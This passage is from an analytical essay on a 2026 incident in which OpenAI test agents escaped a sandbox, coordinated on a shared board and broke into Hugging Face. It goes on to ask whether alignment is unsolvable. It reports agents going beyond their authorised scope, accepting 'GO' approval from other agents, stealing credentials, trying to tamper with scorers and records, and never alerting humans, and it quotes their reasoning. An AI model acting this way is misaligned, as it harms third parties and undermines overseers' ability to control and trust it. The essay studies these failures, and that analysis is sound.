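OpenAI replies that it had tested the sandbox and that the agents got out by combining flaws nobody knew about. This is a reasonable defence on internet access, but the agents did not need an unknown flaw to leave one another messages. Wijk and colleagues explain that the package store was not designed to keep its users apart.

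The organisational failure began in May, when an internal team first saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes OpenAI's technical report as an admission that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI wrote in the report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but wrote "should have" in the summary it published the same day.

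OpenAI may also have received a more general warning. The Stack cites a Financial Times report that someone warned the company its training approach could lead to a breakaway hacking incident, after models showed in earlier tests that they could escape their environments.

Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, thinks OpenAI's mistake was judging the model's intent only once. In his view, reported in *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026), a long task creates new risks as it goes on, so whenever an agent gains a new capability, its developer should decide again whether to continue. By that standard, OpenAI should have reconsidered its tests when agents first reached the internet in May, and again when they gained administrator access in June.

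If the staff who saw the message board had stopped the runs and told the people in charge, the July attack would probably not have happened. But stopping the runs would not have changed the model, so its tendencies would have remained until OpenAI retrained it or stopped using it.

### Obedience to a badly set goal

Some experts think it is wrong to describe what happened as misbehaviour. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, told Scientific American that the agent had not run amok: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." He added that it did so by cheating.

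Trent (2026), in *Rogue AI isn't rebellion. It's obedience*, illustrates the idea with a satnav. A user asks for the fastest route to the airport, and the satnav, which minimises only travel time, sends the car through a park. It has solved the problem it was given and is not malicious. Trent blames ambiguous goals, excessive permissions, weak containment and poor monitoring, and recommends ordinary engineering remedies such as strict permissions and human approval for risky actions.

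Much of this account is right. The agents showed no sign of resentment or of a long-standing plan against OpenAI. They were mostly trying to pass a test that OpenAI had told them to take, and OpenAI had deliberately trained the main model to be persistent.

But the satnav drives through the park because it has no information that this is unacceptable, and the agents did. Wijk and colleagues checked samples of 10 to 30 transcripts for signs that agents understood they were doing something unintended. Agents often said they were, and the researchers found none that had concluded that attacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope and explained why it would carry on: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

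The samples were small, and a model's written reasoning is an incomplete record of what causes its actions. But the transcripts rule out the simplest form of the obedience account, in which the agents did not realise there was a limit.

A misunderstanding also doesn't easily explain how many agents joined. Of the 533 agents already established on the board, about 20% were taking part when one agent confirmed that it could extract files from Hugging Face's servers. The share then rose quickly to more than 90%, although the agents had no more authorisation than before.

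A few agents refused to take part. OpenAI quotes one that described the activity on the board as "clearly infrastructure hacking" and added, "We should not." Another called it "clearly unethical" and wrote, "We won't." Others took part but declined to take particular actions. One agent had a key that would have let it restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. It decided against both because of the ethical risk, but kept using stolen credentials.

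In one exchange, an agent found email credentials on a machine that agents had already hacked. It considered writing politely to the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but worried that this might count as social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system), so it asked the board for consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed the email, and the first complied. The agent that vetoed it had itself found the Hugging Face credentials and worked out how to extract files from the company's servers.

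These cases show that the models could recognise unauthorised access and sometimes refrain from it. Copies of the same models, with the same kind of task and access to the same board, made different decisions. The problem was that ethical concerns rarely stopped an agent from continuing.

Some agents accepted permission from other agents. OpenAI describes an agent that wanted to run code on Hugging Face's systems but paused because the user had asked it to attack only the test's target. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first wrote, "Wow crucial: GO authorization arrived!" and continued. It may have been confused about who could approve the attack, which is a more innocent failing than ignoring a known limit. But it still failed to follow the developers' intentions, since one agent on a test cannot authorise another to attack a company.

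No agent told a human. Wijk and colleagues searched all the transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered it. Some thought that reporting was not their task, and others saw no easy way to do it. One wrote, "We can notify? No user." OpenAI could have made reporting easier, but the agents that saw no easy way to report didn't look for one, despite the effort they put into finding routes to the internet.

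### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

The details of the scoring make it hard to defend the obedience account by arguing that the agents were obeying the score rather than the wording of the prompt. On this view, they were told to succeed and did whatever success required.

Within about four hours of the first message on the main board, agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could produce the right flag for any task. OpenAI's scorer would have accepted these flags, but the agents did not submit them and stop, because some had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained by cheating. Agents that had already seen their own flag called themselves "poisoned", because they expected the scorer to find it in their records.

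OpenAI had never implemented this check. It calls the result a "failed metagame", meaning that the agents reasoned incorrectly about how OpenAI was testing them. Some agents continued to attack Hugging Face days after finding the correct flag. OpenAI concludes, "The agents did all of this for no improvement on evaluation score."

The actual score therefore did not require the attack. The agents were trying to satisfy a scorer they had imagined, and they expected it to enforce the rule they were breaking. If they were obeying anything, it was a goal of passing by any means, which nobody wrote in the instructions. Such a goal most likely came from training, in which case the obedience account amounts to saying that the agents acted on a disposition they had learned.

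OpenAI and the investigators describe the motive somewhat differently. OpenAI's technical report has the agents cheating "by finding the solutions online", although its summary also discusses their worries about the scorer. Wijk and colleagues found that the most common reason for joining was to learn how the scorer worked in order to trick it or tamper with it. They had AI analysts examine 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour:

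| Reason that appeared in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Most agents had several reasons for breaking in. The analysts judged that about 60% were mainly after the scorer and about 30% were mainly after solutions or earlier records. The investigators had no time to check these labels closely and thought the two motives were often hard to tell apart, since an agent might want records of earlier attempts to learn about the scorer. The disagreement with OpenAI is therefore mostly about emphasis. The emphasis matters because an agent that tampers with a scorer is trying to defeat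 the check people use to find out what it did, while one that steals an answer is trying to avoid the work. In this case, though, the scorer was automatic, and the agents were rarely trying to deceive people.

Some agents even gave up their own chances of success. The group wanted to know what the scorer did after an agent submitted its answer, but submitting ended the agent's run. So agents recruited others to submit early and leave behind scripts that would report back to the board. One recruit hesitated because it had a very large budget left, but others urged it on. It reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." An agent that only wanted a good score on its own task would have had no reason to do this, though this one may have thought it had little left to lose.

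Either of two changes to the specification might have prevented the break-in. OpenAI could have removed the impossible tasks. The agent that started the main board in July had an impossible task, as did most of the agents seeking help there. Or OpenAI could have told the agents that the scorer accepted any correct flag. They would then have had no reason to study the scorer and probably would not have broken into Hugging Face, but they would have cheated on the test within hours. Neither change would have made the agents less willing to cheat when an honest attempt failed.

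A clear statement of the limits might have done more. OpenAI later found that the fuller instructions and software setup of its products made attacks of this kind much rarer on the same test. This finding supports the people who blame the specification, because what an agent is told affects how it behaves. The finding doesn't excuse the agents that recognised the limit with the instructions they had.

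### The case that it was a security failure

Many security practitioners draw a simpler lesson, that anyone who runs untrusted code should assume it may be hostile. Here, OpenAI was running agents that it had asked to hack things, with their usual safeguards off. The agents could reach the internet through a shared server, and staff who received an alarm let them continue. On this view, the agents' motives are almost irrelevant, because a competent laboratory would have contained the agents regardless.

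The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan take a middle position in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026). They agree that the incidents are "primarily a security story" and that known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. By control they mean security that limits what an AI agent can do even if it is trying to do something wrong. But they reject the idea that companies need only apply 30-year-old security methods, because agents will become more capable and control will keep up only if companies and researchers invest in it.

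They also argue that alignment alone cannot prevent such incidents, and that extra money would do more good if spent on control. This is plausible when a company runs tens of thousands of agents at once. If training made 99% of them keep to their limits, hundreds could still break them, and if one of those agents posted a way to do so on a shared board, the others could use it.

Kapoor and Narayanan dispute the assumption that a rogue agent leads to an endless list of catastrophes, and would rather identify specific risks, such as autonomous hacking, and defend against each. They take some comfort that the behaviour became public while agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding their tracks. They also admit that in their earlier work they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

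Cutting the package store's connection to the internet is the single change that best fits this account. Fixing individual flaws was not enough: OpenAI repaired the store in early July, and agents were back on the internet within days. Without that connection, they probably could not have reached Hugging Face.

A better sandbox would not have stopped the agents from trying to cheat, however. Before the attack began, most activity on the board already consisted of attempts to cheat on OpenAI's own test by replacing the programs the agents had to exploit, altering the records of their own actions, or interfering with the scorer.

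### The case that it was an alignment failure

This is why many people in AI safety don't think poor security was the main cause. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, argued in July in *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation* that better infrastructure and safeguards will not be enough if models keep improving. He wrote that developers have to fix the training process so that models stop behaving like this, and added, "We do not know how to do that."

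Kapoor and Narayanan cite Mowshowitz and Redwood Research as examples of the AI safety community's view that the incidents are largely a crisis for alignment. They say the community expects alignment to get harder as agents learn to reason covertly, and incidents to become more common and more damaging. The July transcripts offer limited support for the prediction about covert reasoning. At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their records, but they were usually very open about it in their written reasoning.

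The strongest evidence for this account is that some agents refused. They had the same access to the board and worked in the same insecure environment as the others, but they left Hugging Face alone.

The single change here would have been for OpenAI to stop rewarding agents in training for cheating and for probing systems outside their task. Unlike repairing the sandbox, this would have changed what the agents were trying to do, but it is also much harder. OpenAI says it had already patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it had seen, and that some still slip through as tasks become more complex. Nobody knows how many it would have had to catch to prevent the attack.

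People who blame alignment can accept that other things failed too. In *More on an internal OpenAI model hacking into HuggingFace*, Mowshowitz called the days without human monitoring "a colossal failure of supervision and procedure" and listed this as a fault alongside misaligned models and weak infrastructure. A model can also be called misaligned without having the same aim in every setting. The effect of OpenAI's product instructions suggests that the tendency to attack depended heavily on context.

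### How far premise 2 holds

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies to AI a method that safety-critical industries have used for decades. Investigators using this method treat a system, including the people who run it, as a set of controls, and look for hazards in how the parts interact rather than for a single broken part. The method suits the Hugging Face attack well. A broken task led an agent to search its surroundings, the agent came into contact with other agents through the shared package store, they had learned in training to use what they found, and the staff who noticed did not stop them. Interrupting any of these steps might have prevented the attack.

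Alignment may have been part of the failure even though better security would have prevented the attack. Premise 2 is only that the failure was not confined to the barriers, and the evidence supports that. Alignment, as defined here, includes keeping to the limits people set, and many agents crossed a limit they had correctly described. This finding applies to particular models, though, and mostly to one research model that had been rewarded for similar behaviour.

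OpenAI calls the attack an outlier caused by a "rare and unexpected confluence" of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. The exact combination may well be rare, but its parts were connected. Agents looked for help because their tasks were impossible, and they had time to find it because they were persistent. Developers want persistence for its own sake, and OpenAI doubts that it can keep every broken task out of its training.

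## Whether failures can show that a problem is unsolvable

If the Hugging Face attack was partly a failure of alignment, it is evidence against the methods OpenAI used to train and contain its agents. Whether it is also evidence that nobody can align AI depends on what "unsolvable" means, and people use the word for at least four different claims.

### Four meanings of "unsolvable"

The strongest claim is that alignment is impossible in principle, meaning that no method could ever work because success would contradict logic, mathematics or physical law. To prove this, someone would have to define alignment, state premises that hold for every system in question, and derive a contradiction. A single AI system shown to meet the definition would refute the claim.

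A weaker claim is that nobody can guarantee alignment, even if somebody achieves it. A company might train a system that never oversteps its limits, yet be unable to prove beforehand that it never will. To establish the weaker claim, somebody would have to show that every way of checking a system can be wrong. Most engineering already lacks such guarantees. No airline can guarantee that its next flight will land safely, but people board because a crash is very unlikely.

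Remmelt Ellen (2023), in *The Control Problem*, draws a similar distinction. Ellen campaigns for restrictions on AI development and writes about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as machinery that keeps learning and can maintain itself without people. He uses "uncontainability" to mean that nobody can soundly guarantee that the long-term risk of AGI killing everyone will stay below an acceptable level, and "convergence" to mean that human extinction becomes certain over the long term. He argues for both, but thinks uncontainability alone is reason enough never to build AGI. That may be right, but it is a judgement about what risks people should accept, and it leaves open the possibility that an AGI would turn out to be safe.

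Failures are directly relevant to the claim that alignment is infeasible with present methods. To establish that claim, researchers would have to apply the best available methods competently and in combination, and find that they still fall short. The July attack did not test this, because OpenAI had left out protections it already used elsewhere. Even a well-supported claim about present methods can go out of date when someone invents a better method.

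Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI safety research, is among the most pessimistic people in the field, but he rejects the claim that alignment is unsolvable. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), an essay on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website, he says that none of his argument is about anything being "impossible in principle". If researchers had a textbook from a hundred years in the future with all the simple ideas that work reliably, he thinks they could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He compares this to a change in the activation function, a small component of neural networks. For decades researchers mostly used the sigmoid, which passes training signals poorly through many layers. Its replacement, the ReLU, made deep networks much easier to train, though it does little more than turn negative numbers into zero and nothing had prevented researchers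 from using it earlier.

In a line that Ellen quotes, Yudkowsky says the field is not on course to solve the problem in practice before the first attempt that really matters. To show that alignment is infeasible in the time available, someone would have to forecast how fast safety methods will improve and when dangerous systems will arrive. The arrival date depends partly on what companies decide. For example, in August OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones.

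Slowing AI development helps if there is too little time to solve alignment, but if alignment is impossible in principle, slowing down only postpones the moment when people must abandon the project or accept the consequences.

### How good alignment has to be

Each of the four claims also depends on how much alignment someone wants. Yampolskiy's "perpetual safety machine" must never make a mistake, however long it runs. A company that wants an agent to sort invoices needs far less, such as a low enough rate of serious errors on that task, with those permissions, for as long as it uses the agent. An agent that manages a power grid would need a much lower rate. Evidence that alignment is good enough for sorting invoices therefore does little to show that it is good enough for managing the grid. Proof that alignment can never be perfect also does little to show that a company can't safely use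 an agent for its invoices.

Some pessimists do not demand perfection. In the same essay, Yudkowsky asks only for a significant chance that anybody survives, and he thinks even this is too difficult on the present course. Ellen's definition of uncontainability also allows for some acceptable level of risk, although he does not specify it. They therefore disagree with optimists about whether developers can meet even a low standard with systems far more capable than today's.

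### One failure and every possible method

Alignment is impossible only if every possible combination of training, instructions and containment fails to make an agent safe. The July attack showed that one combination failed, which refutes any claim that it was safe but does not rule out that another would work.

The attack established that one method is unsafe, but the problem is unsolvable only if every possible method is unsafe. That conclusion would follow only with premises 3 and 4, that every sufficiently capable agent has the same fault and that nobody can remove it.

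Further failures of the same method don't establish those premises. If OpenAI had repeated the July test without changing anything and the agents had broken out again, investigators would have learned that the first result wasn't a fluke, but almost nothing about other methods. Failures of methods that differ in important ways are stronger evidence. If laboratories trained agents without rewarding cheating, gave them only tasks they could solve, told them clearly what was off limits, and still saw the same behaviour, each of those remedies would look weaker. The British government's test provides some evidence of this kind because it involved another developer's model, though that model was trained with the same general approach. But there is no end to the possible methods, so nobody can rule them all out by trying them one at a time.

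Good behavior by some agents does not show that the problem is solvable, either. The agents that declined to attack Hugging Face showed that those models could refuse in those circumstances, but not that anyone can make refusal reliable. Copies of the same models joined the attack.

Ellen's follow-up post, *What do you mean with ‘alignment is solvable in principle’?* (2025), lists some similar arguments that he has seen several times from optimists: that humans are generally intelligent and can align with one another, that language models already do much of what people want, and that engineers have solved other problems that once seemed impossible. Each argument uses something that has gone well to support a claim about systems that do not exist yet.

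The argument from humans is the most interesting of these because a single example can prove that something is possible. Under Ellen's 2023 post, a commenter argued that human minds can represent values such as happiness and act on them robustly, so AIs could in principle do so too. A second commenter accepted that humans prove general intelligence is possible, but asked which less intelligent thing humanity had remained aligned with. A third pointed out that humans cannot rewrite themselves as an AGI might, and that people who would never torture an animal still buy food from producers that treat animals terribly. Humans are therefore decent evidence that a mind can hold such values, but poor evidence that the values would survive if the mind became much more powerful or could alter itself.

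### The argument from a long record of failure

The historical part of Ellen's argument relies on the idea that decades without a solution may prove more than a single incident does. He asks where the field stands after two decades of work on the control problem, and contrasts two things Yudkowsky wrote. In 2008 Yudkowsky wrote that a problem may come to seem less impossible after someone has studied it for a year or five. In 2022 he published a long list of reasons to expect disaster. Ellen wonders whether researchers have made the overall problem more tractable since then, or have mainly found more sub-problems for which they have at best partial solutions.

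He then lists problems that clever people worked on for years or centuries before somebody showed that they had no solution, including building a perpetual motion machine and finding a set of axioms that would settle every mathematical question. The mathematician David Hilbert had worked for thirty years on secure foundations for mathematics when he declared, "We must know. We will know!" By then Kurt Gödel had found his first incompleteness theorem, which shows that no consistent system of the kind Hilbert wanted can prove every truth of arithmetic. Ellen suggests that safe AGI could be "the perpetual motion machine of our time", and he concludes that nobody should accept a founder's assurance that a problem is solvable.

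But he grants that flying machines and a controlled flight to the Moon also seemed impossible, and that alignment could turn out to be solvable but very hard. When a commenter objected that 20 years with almost no progress was not strong evidence of impossibility, since foundational problems in better-funded fields have lasted longer, the reply was that it was not strong evidence "by itself". History has examples of both outcomes, so a selective list of failures or triumphs can make solving alignment look hopeless or inevitable. The important question is how people found out whether their problem was solvable.

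#### Perpetual motion

Inventors had been failing to build perpetual motion machines for centuries when Leonardo da Vinci told them, in a passage that Ellen quotes, to take their place with the alchemists. In 1775 the French Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine proposals for them. The Academy was right, even though physicists did not formulate the conservation of energy, the law that now settles the question, until the 1840s.

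Perpetual motion is about the best historical case of people learning from failure that something is impossible. Some of the founders of thermodynamics even took its impossibility as a starting point. But the failed machines became part of a general law only because physicists found a quantity, energy, that they could measure in every process, not just in inventors' machines. Energy was conserved as it changed between heat, motion and electricity. A physicist today can therefore reject a perpetual motion design without examining its wheels and magnets, because no machine can put out more energy than went in or was stored there.

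Nobody has found a comparable quantity for alignment, one that researchers can measure in every AI system, good or bad, and that shows why a good system cannot exist. If somebody found one, the failures of 2026 might look in retrospect like the failed wheels and magnets. Without it, they show only that particular things went wrong.

#### Trisecting an angle

The Academy's announcement of 1775 also covered attempts to trisect an angle. The problem is to divide any given angle into three equal parts with only a compass and an unmarked straightedge. People tried for about two thousand years before the French mathematician Pierre Wantzel proved in 1837 that it cannot be done for every angle.

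His proof does not depend on how many people had failed. Each step with a compass and straightedge amounts to solving an equation of degree one or two, so any length that somebody can construct from a length of 1 must satisfy an irreducible equation (one that does not break into simpler factors) whose degree is a power of two. Trisecting a 60-degree angle would mean constructing the cosine of 20 degrees, which is a solution of

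8x³ − 6x − 1 = 0.

This cubic equation has no rational solution, so it is irreducible. Its degree, three, is not a power of two, so no sequence of permitted steps can produce the required length. The proof rules out even constructions that nobody has thought of, which a list of failed attempts could not do.

Wantzel's proof does not apply to a straightedge with two marks on it, which Archimedes knew how to use to trisect an angle. Even with the permitted tools, which cannot trisect every angle exactly, anyone can get as close as they like by repeatedly halving angles, because ¼ + 1/16 + 1/64 and so on approaches ⅓. For a 60-degree angle, five terms of this sum give an answer within about a fiftieth of a degree, which is accurate enough for carpentry.

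Another commenter on Ellen's post similarly said that researchers had come to understand all the problems on his list well, and had proved them impossible or solved them "for relaxed cases". One of Ellen's examples is a database spread over many computers. When the connection between them breaks, the database cannot both keep answering every request and ensure that all its answers agree. Engineers temporarily give up one or the other, depending on what the database is for, and banks and online shops keep working. Ellen agreed that the field should study relaxed cases as well as strict impossibility.

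#### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 the mathematician Bernhard Riemann hypothesized that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line. Maier observes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that people announced proofs every year and almost all were wrong. By 2026 people had been failing to prove the hypothesis for 167 years, including some of the best mathematicians who ever lived.

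On 20 November 2026 the number theorist Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with the company's AI model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. The long record of failed attempts had been no sign that a proof was impossible. Each wrong proof had contained its own mistake, which had no bearing on whether a correct proof existed.

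The communities used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's code proved exactly the statement of the hypothesis that experts had already vetted. Dozens of people compiled the code. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the result, and two of those checkers have been formally proved never to accept a false one. Alignment researchers have no agreed statement to compare a proposed solution with, and no program that could check it. An alignment method might therefore work for years without anybody being able to say that the problem was solved.

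### Who has to prove what

Ellen is right that nobody has proved alignment solvable either. He quotes Yampolskiy, who wrote in 2021 that nobody had published a proof, or even a rigorous argument, that the problem of controlling AGI may be solvable in principle. Yampolskiy added that computer scientists normally check that a problem does not belong to a class of unsolvable problems before they invest in solving it. As a hedge, Ellen suggests that a funder that has spent tens of millions of dollars on the assumption that a solution exists could spend a few million investigating whether it does.

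The proposal is sensible, but researchers do not always follow the supposed rule of checking first whether a problem can be solved. Mathematicians are trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis without knowing whether a proof exists. A failed proof, however, harms nobody. Ellen's most serious point is that people cannot discover whether AGI is safe by building one and watching what happens, because if it is unsafe, there may be nobody left to try again. He asks whether testing one possibly safe AGI after another would be any better than medieval inventors testing one perpetual motion machine after another.

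The burden of proof depends on what someone is claiming or proposing to do. A person who says that nobody will ever align AI has to support a claim about every possible method. A company that wants to build something capable of killing everyone is asking others to bear a risk, so it should have to show that the risk is acceptable. It can't do that just by pointing out that its critics haven't proved alignment impossible. But if the company fails to show that its system is safe, it doesn't follow that no safe system could exist, just as a drug regulator can reject a medicine that hasn't been shown to be safe without concluding that the disease is incurable.

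Besides appealing to history and the burden of proof, Ellen says a proof should define control, AGI and safety, state the rules that any such physical system must obey, and look for a contradiction. He then sketches an argument credited to his mentor, Forrest Landry. In this argument, a self-sufficient AGI would have to keep replacing its own parts. Parts whose side effects happened to help them persist and multiply would become more common, much as in natural selection. No control system could detect and correct more than a small fraction of those side effects. Since machines and human bodies need different conditions, the environment would gradually shift towards what machines need, until people could no longer live in it.

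A commenter named Mitchell took the argument seriously but did not think its conclusion followed necessarily. He thought some intelligent systems might manage these pressures and others might not, and that a civilisation of AIs might keep a rule against exploiting the Earth, as Hindus in India have long refused to eat cattle. He considered the points raised "at best" arguments for practical unsolvability. Ellen answered that 4,000 years of Hinduism is short by the standards of evolution, that cows and humans need nearly the same environment, and that almost all the machines would have to show restraint. Ellen also wrote that practical unsolvability would be enough to justify restricting AI development.

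That reply narrows the dispute considerably, because Ellen's policy does not depend on the boldest claim. He says his post includes no formal derivation, so the step from "selection would push in this direction" to "no design could resist it" remains unproved. The argument also has little to do with the break-ins. OpenAI's agents copied credentials and left messages for one another, but they did not manufacture their own hardware, so the July attack does not show whether machines that did would escape all control.

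### What one breach reveals about a rate

Whether an agent is aligned well enough for a stated use depends on how often it fails. People tend to misjudge what they can infer about that rate from a single failure, because agents run in such large numbers.

Suppose that each run of an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious breach, and that the runs are independent, so that what happens in one makes no difference to any other. The chance that a run passes without a breach is 0.9999. The chance that 30,000 runs all pass without one is

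0.9999^30,000 ≈ e⁻³ ≈ 0.05.

An agent that avoids a breach in 99.99% of runs still has about a 95% chance of causing at least one in 30,000 runs, and on average it will cause three. This scale is realistic, since OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in its July experiments. To bring the chance of any breach in 30,000 runs down to 1%, a developer would need a breach rate of about 1 in 3 million runs.

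A report that an AI agent broke into a company could mean that agents of that type often break in, or that they almost never do but somebody ran a great many of them. These possibilities call for different remedies, and readers can't tell which is true unless the report also includes the number of runs.

The same equation shows how little a clean record proves. Suppose that a company runs an agent n times, independently, and sees no breach. The true rate could still be above zero. To find how high it could plausibly be, statisticians look for the rate p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

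(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

By the "rule of three", the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 1% after 300 runs without a breach, and about 1 in 10,000 after 30,000. If the true rate were above the bound, the company would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no breach. The true rate may be far below the bound.

A company would need about 3 million runs without a breach to support a claim that breaches happen less than once in a million runs. No finite number of clean runs can show that the breach rate is zero, so testing alone can never show that an agent is perfectly aligned. In this sense, alignment is impossible to guarantee. But the more clean runs a company records, the lower the upper limit it can put on the breach rate, and for many uses a low enough limit is sufficient.

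A single breach doesn't overturn such a record either. If one occurs in n runs, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from about 3/n to about 4.7/n. One breach in 30,000 runs would disprove the belief that the agent could never fail, but someone could still believe that it fails less than once in 5,000 runs.

### Agents that influence one another

Both calculations assume independent runs, but the Hugging Face agents influenced one another. Wijk and colleagues describe how the break-in grew out of messages between agents. The agent that had started the main message board asked whether anybody had credentials for Hugging Face. The agent that answered also found the first way of extracting private information from the company's servers, and hundreds of other agents used it. Because most of the agents were using a method that another agent had found, it makes little sense to ask how likely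 each was to break in alone.

Some agents also directed others. The board's founder passed its notes to one of these agents, which had the same task but a much larger budget. While it was active, this agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. In a random sample of 30 agents, Wijk and colleagues found that nine had at some point received work that traced back to it. If this agent had stopped early, many others would have spent their time differently.

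Influence of this kind can make breaches rarer but larger. Suppose 30,000 runs consist of 300 groups of 100 agents, and each group has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a breach in which all its members take part. Each agent's chance of taking part in a breach is still 1 in 10,000, and the average number of agents involved is still three. But the chance of any breach falls from 95% to about 3%, and each breach involves 100 agents at once. A company could have a clean record for a long time and then suffer a very large incident. Its clean record would also be weaker evidence of safety than it seemed, because 30,000 runs in 300 groups are only 300 independent trials. With no breaches, the upper bound on the chance of a breach would be about 1% per group, instead of the 1 in 10,000 per run that 30,000 independent runs would give.

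Real agents are neither fully independent nor locked together, and statisticians have a standard correction for cases in between. If ρ measures how alike the members of a group behave, from 0 for independence to 1 for identical behaviour, then n agents in one group carry about as much information about a rate as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Nobody has measured ρ for the July agents. But if it were as low as 0.1, the 533 agents already established on the board would be worth about ten independent observations. If it were 0.5, they would be worth about two. Adding agents to the same board hardly helps, since with ρ at 0.1 the total can never exceed ten.

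The formula still assumes that each agent has a fixed tendency to break in, which is doubtful here. If OpenAI launched about 30,000 agents, the roughly 700 attackers were a little over 2% of them. Neither that figure nor the joining rate of over 90% among established agents is the chance that an agent working alone would have attacked Hugging Face. The 2% is a share of all the agents, including many that never found the board, and the 90% describes agents that had already spent hours reading messages from others who were cheating. A company that tested agents one at a time, in properly separated sandboxes, might measure a very low rate of break-ins and then find a much higher one when it let the agents communicate.

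### Tests with the safeguards reduced

A measured rate of misbehaviour also depends on the test conditions. Testing with safeguards off, as OpenAI did in July, is a reasonable way to measure ability, but a poor way to estimate how often an agent will misbehave in ordinary use. OpenAI likewise says that later incidents in tests run by outside organisations, including the British government, occurred under conditions that "did not reflect ordinary deployment".

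OpenAI found that ChatGPT's instructions and software can cut the rate at which a model compromises infrastructure on ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. In the earlier example, a hundredfold cut would lower the rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million, and the chance of at least one breach in 30,000 independent runs would drop from 95% to about 3%.

That result is a reason not to project the July figures directly on to products, but the figures are still relevant. The hundredfold drop comes from OpenAI's own test on a single benchmark, and OpenAI says that the rate "can" fall that far, not that it will for every model and task. Running more agents can also cancel out the drop, since a company that runs a hundred times as many agents at a hundredth of the rate should expect as many breaches as before. And the German wiki episode did not involve a hacking test.

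## Whether the cause is unavoidable

A few failures can teach people about a whole class of systems if they reveal a mechanism that the class shares. In 1954 two Comet airliners broke up in flight. Investigators concluded that each flight had stretched the pressurised cabin slightly, until the metal cracked from fatigue. Every pressurised metal cabin goes through the same cycle, so the accidents were evidence about airliners that had never crashed. Engineers later designed cabins that tolerate fatigue and inspected them for cracks, so the accidents didn't show that safe airliners were impossible.

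According to premise 3, the break-ins of 2026 came from a cause present in any sufficiently capable agent. This is the best repair of the argument, because a shared cause could support a general conclusion, which a count of incidents can't do. One main candidate for this cause is that developers can only reward an imperfect substitute for what they want. The other is that access and resources help with almost any goal, so capable agents tend to seek them whatever their task.

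### When a better score means a worse result

Developers who train an agent by reinforcement learning usually can't score exactly what they want, so they score a proxy, something easier to measure that normally goes along with it, such as the number of tests a program passes. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse, Howe and colleagues asked when raising the proxy score could make the true result worse.

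They describe an agent by its policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The value J of a policy is the total reward it earns on average, with later rewards usually counting for less. A true reward R₁ and a proxy R₂ are "hackable" if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J₁(π) > J₁(π′) and J₂(π) < J₂(π′).

In other words, switching from π to π′ raises the score and lowers what the developer really wanted.

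In their example, a robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room equally but rewards the robot only for the attic and the bedroom. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, this proxy reward is safe in their sense. The robot may neglect the kitchen, but the proxy never ranks a house with fewer clean rooms above one with more. If the owner rewards only the attic, the proxy is hackable, because it ranks a house where only the attic is clean above one where only the bedroom and kitchen are.

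The safe proxy stops being safe once the robot can act at random. A robot that tosses a coin to decide whether to clean the attic, and does nothing else, scores 0.5 on average under both rewards. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen scores 0 under the proxy but 1 under the true reward, so the proxy ranks it below the coin-tossing robot even though it is better under the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions at random), a proxy reward that can never be hacked must be either trivial or equivalent to the true reward. A trivial reward gives every policy the same value, so an agent can't learn anything from it. An equivalent reward ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward, so it isn't really a simplification.

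The reason is easiest to see for agents that can toss a weighted coin at the start and remember the result. Suppose two rewards are unhackable and neither is trivial. Then some policy is best under both, and another is worst under both. An agent can achieve any value in between by following the best policy with probability λ and the worst one otherwise. Every other policy therefore has the same value as some mixture under the true reward, and as some mixture under the proxy. Suppose a policy matches the mixture with λ = 0.6 under the true reward, but the one with λ = 0.8 under the proxy. The mixture with λ = 0.7 is then better than the policy under the true reward but worse under the proxy, so the pair is hackable, which contradicts the assumption. The two values of λ must therefore be equal for every policy, which means the rewards rank all policies identically. The same result holds for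 agents that can't remember the coin toss, but the proof is longer.

The theorem still holds if developers ignore agents that score badly and consider only policies close to the best possible under the proxy. It also holds if they consider only policies that are nearly deterministic.

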